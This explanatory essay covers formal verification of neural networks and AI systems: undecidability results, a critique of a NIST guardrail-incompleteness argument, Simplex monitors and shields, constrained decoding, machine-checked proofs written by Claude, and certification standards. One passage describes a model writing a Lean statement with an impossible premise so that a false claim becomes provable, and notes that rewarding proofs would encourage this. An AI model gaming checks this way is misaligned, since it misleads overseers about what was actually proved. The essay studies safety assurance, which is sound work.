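Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program eventually stops. So no verifier can decide, for every recurrent network, whether an output ever exceeds a given limit.

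The impossibility result requires both unlimited digits and unlimited steps. If a recurrent network runs for at most 50 steps, it is equivalent to an ordinary network made of 50 copies joined end to end. If it carries 100 numbers of 32 bits each, it has at most 2³²⁰⁰ states, and with no further input it must eventually repeat one. A program could follow the network until a state repeats, although no computer will ever finish the worst cases.

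Undecidability also applies to the class as a whole, so it doesn't prevent proofs about particular networks. For example, the proof about the car in the crosswind covers unlimited time and takes four short steps.

### Transformers

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study transformers that read a whole text and classify it. The problem is to decide whether any text makes a given transformer output 1. Many verification questions take this form, since an output of 1 can stand for a violation.

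The undecidability proof uses a puzzle about square tiles. Rules specify which tiles may lie next to each other and which may lie above each other. The tiles form a triangle, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on. No algorithm can decide, for every set of rules, whether a valid triangle exists with a given first and last tile. For each set of rules, the proof constructs a four-layer transformer that accepts exactly the texts that list a valid triangle row by row. One attention head looks at the next tile, and another jumps ahead by the length of the current row to find the tile's neighbour in the next row. A verifier that could decide, for every transformer, whether it accepts at least one text would solve the puzzle, so no such verifier can exist.

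The construction uses *hardmax*, a simplified attention in which the highest-scoring position gets all the weight (or shares it equally in a tie). The vector for each position i also has to contain i and the sum 0 + 1 + … + i, from which the transformer works out rows and columns. The results change with the assumptions:

| Arithmetic | Length of text | Attention and positions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
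| exact | unlimited | hardmax, positions as above | undecidable |
| about log n bits for a text of n symbols | unlimited | hardmax, positions as above | undecidable |
| any computable | at most n, with n written as n strokes | any class that includes the first row | NP-complete |
| any computable | at most n, with n written in binary | any class that includes the first row | NEXPTIME-complete |
| fixed number of bits | unlimited | softmax or hardmax, positions that repeat periodically | decidable, in NEXPTIME |
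| fixed number of bits | unlimited | softmax or hardmax, any positions | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |

NEXPTIME is like NP, except that the solution may be exponentially long and checking it may take exponential time. It appears in the fourth row because complexity theory measures time against the length of the problem's description. A limit of one million takes only 20 binary digits to write but permits a far longer text. NEXPTIME-hard problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. The proof doesn't assume P ≠ NP or ETH, so the October refutation doesn't affect it.

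Fixed-width arithmetic makes the problem decidable because a transformer that uses it can distinguish only a limited number of situations. If the transformer accepts a very long text, it also accepts a shorter one made by cutting out some stretches. Sälzer and colleagues prove that if the transformer accepts any text, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the transformer's size, so a search can stop at that length.

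These undecidability and hardness proofs all need hardmax, and it is an open question whether they carry over to softmax, which real models use. The analysis also excludes transformers that have a decoder to generate text, because earlier work had shown that idealised versions can simulate any Turing machine, which makes almost every question about them undecidable.

A deployed language model has fixed-width numbers and a maximum input length, so questions about its behaviour on all permitted inputs are decidable, but answering them takes a lot of computation. Agarwal and colleagues note that a verifier that can only run the model must try every input in the worst case, because any input it skips might violate the property. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ inputs of 20 tokens. A verifier that reads the weights does not have this limit, but the bounds it can compute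 for deep transformers are still loose.

### What NIST's proof establishes

In June 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, announced a proof that no finite list of guardrails can protect an AI system from every possible prompt attack. It compared the result to the incompleteness theorem of Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. NIST's Apostol Vassilev gives the full argument in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025).

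The model has a policy that blocks certain prompts, which can be of any length. There are infinitely many blocked prompts, since adding harmless text to one produces another. A checker accepts a statement only if it receives a valid proof of it. The argument, which follows a 1974 version of Gödel's theorem by Gregory Chaitin, then runs as follows:

1. Choose a number n, and for a blocked prompt x consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
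2. There are finitely many programs of up to n bits, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
3. Write a program that goes through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts the statement for some x, and then outputs that x.
4. This program consists of a fixed part and the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits. If the fixed part has 10,000 bits and n is one million, the whole program has about 10,020.
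5. If it ever produced an x, a program of 10,020 bits would have output something that supposedly needs more than a million. So the checker never accepts the statement for any x, although it is true of infinitely many.

Some true statements about the length of programs have no proof that the checker accepts. Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from this, because the unprovable statement concerns how far a prompt can be compressed, not whether a filter recognises it, and the policy blocks every prompt in the argument.

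A filter that blocks every prompt is a finite guardrail, and all five steps apply to it unchanged. Since no prompt gets past it, the theorem can't imply that every filter can be bypassed.

Vassilev also gives a version for prompts that fit into a finite context window. In one case of the proof, short programs can output every blocked prompt, so the chosen statement is false. The proof counts this case as satisfying the theorem because the checker doesn't accept the statement, but a checker shouldn't accept a false statement, so this doesn't show a limitation. The other case repeats the compression argument.

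Gödel-style limits do not apply to a fixed network with a bounded input. Suppose a model always picks the most probable token, runs in fixed arithmetic and stops after 100 tokens. Running it on every prompt of up to 20 tokens would show whether any of them leads to a response that a given oracle rejects. The number of prompts is finite, but checking them all would take 10⁹⁴ runs.

The announcement's practical advice is to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails and plan for quick recovery. This is sensible, but the support for it comes from experience with attacks on real systems.

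### When the property has no definition

Vassilev acknowledges that good and bad behaviour in language models have no universal definition, and uses the organisation's policy instead. This causes a further difficulty for the argument, because Vassilev defines forbidden prompts as the ones the policy blocks, so a harmful prompt that gets through isn't forbidden. Saying that a filter has failed requires a separate definition of harm.

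The definition of "harmful" determines which of the other obstacles applies. Suppose a model writes code, and "harmful" means that the code contains one of 64 insecure patterns, as in BEAVER's tests. A program can quickly check any one response, but the number of possible responses makes verification difficult. If "harmful" means that the code would delete a user's files when run, the question is undecidable even for a single response, because the deletion might come after a calculation that may never end.

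A filter can still be sound without answering that question. If it rejected every program containing a command that can delete a file, it would provably let no harmful program through, provided its list of such commands was complete. It would also reject a program that only deletes its own temporary files.

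## Can a system be guaranteed when the network inside it cannot be verified?

A filter that rejects every program containing a file-deleting command guarantees that no accepted program contains one, whichever language model wrote it. Similarly, in the antibiotic device, a line of code could lower any dose above the safe maximum to that maximum and raise any negative dose to zero. The rest of the compositional proof would then hold for any network.

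### A backup controller that takes over in time

Often no single line of code can make a command safe, because the danger lies several steps ahead. In those cases, engineers use the Simplex architecture, first developed to try out new controllers on critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: an unverified high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the safe controller only has to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety, not do the same job as the high-performance controller.

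Take a car approaching a stationary obstacle d metres away at v metres per second. Its brakes can slow it by b metres per second every second. A network chooses the acceleration, which the engine limits to A, and the monitor makes a decision every T seconds. Before it lets the network act for another interval, it assumes the worst, which is full acceleration throughout, and checks that the brakes could still stop the car afterwards:

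d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2b).

The first two terms are the distance the car covers during the interval, and the last is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by the end of the interval. If the inequality fails, the safe controller brakes at once.

The proof is a short induction. Suppose the car could still stop in time at the last decision.

1. If the check passes, the car can still stop in time at the next decision, whatever the network does in between.
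2. If the check fails, the safe controller brakes from a state in which the car can stop in time, so it does.

This argument uses no property of the network. With v = 20 (72 kilometres per hour), b = 8, A = 2 and T = 0.1, control is taken from the network at 27.5 metres, only 2.5 metres before the last point at which braking would work.

The argument depends on b, the assumed braking deceleration. On a wet road where the car can slow at only 4 metres per second squared, a car that starts braking at 27.5 metres hits the obstacle at 13.4 metres per second, or 48 kilometres per hour. A designer can use b = 4 from the start, but then the monitor takes over at 53 metres even on a dry road, and the crude controller drives more of the time. For more complicated machines, where nobody has a formula for the stopping distance, the monitor can run a reachability analysis during operation.

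The guarantee also depends on the distance d. If d comes from the same perception network that the controller uses, one mistake disables both the controller and the check that uses d. Duplicating the network doesn't help, because identical copies fail on the same images. *GURU* (2026) notes that in nuclear plants, software faults shared by identical copies are the main concern among failures that affect all copies at once, and that the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception by running a simpler, verifiable method alongside the learned one.

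Some systems, such as aircraft, have no obvious safe action because they can't just stop as a car can. One case study in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that inspects underground mines without satellite navigation. If something fails, it retraces its path and lands, but that manoeuvre is autonomous and has to be made safe too. In another, a robot arm grasps space debris. Monitors detected the faults that researchers injected, but tests on a physical rig also revealed gaps in requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

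### Removing unsafe actions one at a time

A shield intervenes less drastically than a backup controller. It uses a model of the environment to work out which actions are unsafe, and blocks or replaces only those. For the car, the same formula works with each possible acceleration in place of A. Suppose the obstacle is 26.8 metres away and the speed is still 20:

| Acceleration | Distance needed | Shield |
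|---|---|---|
| +2 | 27.5 m | blocks |
| 0 | 27.0 m | blocks |
| −2 | 26.5 m | allows |
| −8 | 25.0 m | allows |

The shield lets the network brake gently for another tenth of a second, when the simple monitor would already have braked as hard as possible. According to *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), when safety means that something must never happen, such a shield interferes as little as possible, in the sense that it never blocks an agent that is already safe.

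This no longer works when some risk is acceptable. Suppose a robot may crash with a probability of at most 10 per cent. A natural rule is to block any action after which even the safest behaviour would carry a risk above 10 per cent. But if the robot meets ten shortcuts, each with a 5 per cent risk, the rule allows them all, and taking them all carries a total risk of about 40 per cent.

No cleverer rule solves the problem completely. Suppose chance sends the robot left or right with equal probability, and each side has a safe detour and a shortcut with a 15 per cent risk. A robot that would take the shortcut on only one side has an overall risk of 7.5 per cent, while one that would take it on either side has a risk of 15 per cent. The shield has no information about what the robot would have done on the other side, so to rule out the 15 per cent risk it must block at least one shortcut,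 which also obstructs a safe robot that would have taken only that one. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its shield admits every safe policy, but it makes its own assumptions and uses a different mechanism, which limits the probabilities with which the agent may choose its actions.

Shields also need a model of the environment. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates a shield in a small grid world where an agent on slippery ground has to avoid lava. The software computes the risk of every move from every square and hides from the agent any move whose risk exceeds a limit, set at one in 100 or one in 1,000. How far the agent stays from the lava depends on the limit. The model can be exact because it comes automatically from the program that defines the game, whereas a robot's designers have to estimate theirs. *Robust Shielding*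 learns the model from experience and allows for error in it, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence.

### Restricting the form of a text

Software can restrict a language model's output in a similar way. Before each token, a parser works out which tokens could still lead to a text that a given grammar allows. The software sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities and samples a token. Any finished response is then guaranteed to follow the grammar. Without this restriction there is no such guarantee, because softmax gives every string a nonzero probability.

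The rules can go beyond punctuation and brackets. In 2025 Niels Mündler and colleagues enforced the type system of the programming language TypeScript while a model was writing code, so that the model could not, for example, pass text to a function that expects a number. Their method more than halved the number of programs that failed to compile.

Output that follows a grammar can still be wrong. A program can compile and still delete the wrong files, and a grammar that requires a number in the dose field accepts both 5 and 500. The designer can limit the number to 50, the maximum dose, but the grammar cannot ensure that the dose is right for a particular patient.

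Restricting a model's output to a fixed format can make its answers worse. Suppose the grammar allows only "approve" or "reject". Without this constraint, the model begins with "approve" 90 per cent of the time, but it nearly always adds a condition, such as "only if the scan is clear", and stops after the one word in only 1 per cent of those cases. It begins with "reject" 10 per cent of the time and stops there in 90 per cent of those cases. If we sampled complete responses and discarded those that broke the grammar, "approve" would make up 0.009/(0.009 + 0.09), or about 9 per cent, of the remainder. Enforcing the grammar token by token produces "approve" 90 per cent of the time, because the parser accepts the first word and then cuts off the condition.

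### Outputs that come with a proof

A proof can cover the meaning of a model's output as well as its form, if somebody has stated that meaning. The model delivers a program with a formal proof, which a small checker accepts or rejects. People then don't need to trust the model, for the same reason that they don't need to trust a verifier that produces certificates. The guarantee covers only that program.

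Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest trial of this so far, which the company ran with the formal-methods firm Theorem. Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. It didn't write the libraries, but the method would apply to code from any source.

The specifications came from existing fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a short program that feeds a library huge numbers of semi-random inputs and waits for it to crash. The researchers turned each test into a statement of the familiar kind:

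for every input x shorter than 64 megabytes: the program, run on x, exits normally.

Claude wrote proofs that 239 programs exit normally, which rules out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions. The core of the theorem prover Rocq checked the proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction, and nobody will ever read them. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Where Claude changed the code, the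 proof applies to the repaired version, not the one people already have installed.

The proofs apply only to code compiled for RISC-V processors, in a model where each program runs in a single thread with a fixed amount of memory and contains all its libraries. The model excludes bugs caused by multiple threads, libraries loaded at run time or faulty hardware. Most servers use x86 processors, whose instruction set is harder to describe formally. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, Leip (2026) presented what he believes is the first published machine-checked proof covering a complete x86 program under Linux, in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*.

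Both projects work on compiled code, so the compiler doesn't have to be correct. Other software that a proof assumes is correct can still have bugs. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a Lean-verified implementation of the compression library zlib exposed a buffer overflow in the runtime software underneath it.

The property is also weak. A library for decoding pictures could satisfy it by returning a blank picture for every file, unless the fuzz test checks the picture. Stronger properties need a specification of what the program should do, and the study includes two examples. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib conforms to the published standard for the format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that the interpreter follows a formal account of how Python behaves. Since that account could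 be wrong, the researchers compared the interpreter with the real Python interpreter on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed on 99.95 per cent of them and differed on about 850, and OpenNET describes those differences as known edge cases.

### Can language models write the specifications too?

Luckily, people had already written the fuzz tests over many years. Most software has no such collection of tests, so a language model would have to write the specification as well.

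Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, tested six models on 164 small programming problems. One of them asks for a program that sorts every third element of a list and leaves the others in place. A correct specification has three conditions:

- the output contains the same elements as the input
- the other positions are unchanged
- the elements at every third position are in order.

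Each condition matters. Without the first, a program could overwrite every third element with 0 and pass.

The researchers tested each specification by requiring a language model to prove in Rocq that the specification accepts correct pairs of input and output, an average of 756 per problem. The language model then tried to prove that the specification also accepts ten wrong pairs, which would show that the specification was too loose. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed both stages on 46 problems, or 28 per cent.

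That figure is a poor measure of how many of its specifications were wrong. With the same prover, specifications written by human experts passed the first stage on only 50 problems, so most failures probably come from the proving. The clearest defect was that Gemini's specifications failed to compile for 36 of the 164 problems, and GPT-5's for 54. Yang and colleagues also found that specifications which passed all the correct examples nearly always rejected the wrong ones, though problems this simple leave little room for vague specifications.

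The models date from late 2025 or earlier and had three attempts at each proof. Arora, Spitters and a colleague at Aarhus University (2026) tested Claude Code, which can keep revising its work, on a similar benchmark called CLEVER. It wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8 per cent of the problems and completed the whole task, from specification to proved program, for 98.1 per cent. Yang and colleagues cite a figure of 0.6 per cent for earlier attempts at the whole task. Current tools have therefore largely overcome the difficulty on short textbook problems.

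Errors are harder to see in formal models of real systems, and *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects examples. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but readers can judge the examples on their merits. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how the database Etcd keeps its copies consistent, it produced essentially the textbook algorithm from the appendix of a well-known paper. The model passed every check but bore little resemblance to Etcd. Formal models written by leading language models scored nearly 100 per cent on syntax and about 46 per cent on agreement with the actual code.

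In another example, researchers gave a model the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The model translated the claim into Lean with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition is never true, and the false claim becomes provable. Any proof checker would accept the proof. Rewarding a model whenever a proof goes through would encourage it to produce statements like this.

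A person therefore has to read the specification, but not the proof. Succinct, a blockchain company, found in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that most of the human work went into statements and definitions, which took dozens of rounds of review. For a complete cryptographic protocol, that can mean checking a thousand lines of Lean, though this was still much easier than checking the original argument by hand. Approaches that leave people out are better judged as a way of finding bugs. Syme (2026), in *Lean Squad*, reports more than 1,200 theorems about three codebases with almost no human labour. The real bugs it found in a drone's autopilot matter more than the number of theorems, which depends on what the tool selected to prove.

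### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and 14 other researchers proposed extending this approach to AI systems that act in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* calls for three components:

- a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which states what effects are acceptable in terms of that model
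- a *verifier*, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the model, or a proved limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Anthropic's study fits this pattern. The world model is the formal account of the processor and Linux, the specification is the fuzz test, and the verifier is Rocq with Claude. Software is the most favourable case because people designed the processor to follow exact rules that a world model can copy, whereas a hospital or a road has no such rules.

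Critics of the proposal focus on whether the model matches the physical world. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, and that for physical systems the best we can hope for is guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. Even with a perfect set of laws, we would need data about the starting conditions that nobody can collect. For example, suppose a verifier proves that the probability of disaster is at most one in a million in the model, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. The overall limit on the probability of disaster is then about 1 per cent, and proving one in a billion instead would barely lower it.

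Writing the specification is just as hard. There is no agreed way to express "no harm to people" in the variables of any model. *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zheng, Baruah and Thompson, 2026) summarises a meeting at which Ruzica Piskac made a similar point, that people often can't formalise legal and ethical requirements in advance. She proposes examining a system after the event instead, by computing what it would have done in slightly different circumstances.

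Proponents have several replies, some in the original proposal and others in Nora Ammann's 2025 answer to critics. A world model doesn't have to be exact. It can include a range of behaviours, as the car's model does for gusts of wind, and the proof holds if reality stays within that range. Monitors can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a safe fallback when they diverge, as in Simplex. The model only has to cover the system's task, so a system that runs a power grid needs only a model of the grid. Engineers already accept guarantees of this kind for bridges and aircraft, where calculations also rest on simplified physics. AI could also write models that are too large for people to write unaided.

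The disagreement is mostly about scope. The replies are convincing for the grid, where the equations are known and a fallback exists. They are much weaker for a general assistant that talks to people, because nobody can say what range of human reactions the model should include. The last reply also supports the other side, because the models in the Etcd example had so little to do with the code they described.

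Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to the idea through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed. The original plan had three strands: mathematical languages and tools for writing world models and specifications, machine learning to produce systems with proofs, and trials in areas such as energy and health care. In late 2025 ARIA dropped a planned £18 million award to a single organisation for the machine-learning strand, because general-purpose models were improving quickly without it, and shifted the emphasis to the tools. This shift fits the evidence on software, where finding proofs has become the easier part.

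### What certifiers accept

Manufacturers have to convince a regulator before they can sell an aircraft or a car, and regulators have long experience with conventional software. Since 2011, an aviation supplement called DO-333 has let manufacturers replace some tests with formal proofs. A proof about a safe controller or monitor written in ordinary code can therefore count towards certification today. An industry standard, ASTM F3269, covers the overall arrangement and describes how to use run-time assurance to keep an aircraft with complex functions within safe limits.

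The rules for the network itself are newer. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for systems that assist people or work with them. The agency asks developers to define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that the training data cover them, and provide evidence that the trained network is stable and generalises to new data. Formal methods can provide some of that evidence but are not required. EASA had explored them with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace in a 2023 study of a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last. In November 2025 EASA proposed turning the guidance into formal rules.

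The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint process standard for machine learning in aviation (ARP6983 or ED-324), which *GURU* described as still in development in November 2026. The standard, like EASA's guidance, places learned components in a process with independent verification. Nuclear regulation is more restrictive. According to *GURU*, the US regulator, in its assessment, expects physics-based models for any function significant for safety.

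Road vehicles come under several standards at once. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. It recommends formal verification for software at the two highest of its four risk levels, and it assumes that somebody has specified what the software should do. A perception network may miss a pedestrian without malfunctioning in this sense. ISO 21448 covers such cases, where a system works as designed but is still dangerous, and it relies heavily on analysing and testing driving scenarios. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for AI, including its data and its monitoring after release. UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence for each step.

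None of these road standards requires a proof about a network. In a safety case for the braking car, the induction would support only the claim that the car stops in time if the distance and the brakes are as assumed. The manufacturer would need road tests to support the value of b, and another kind of evidence for every distance the cameras report.
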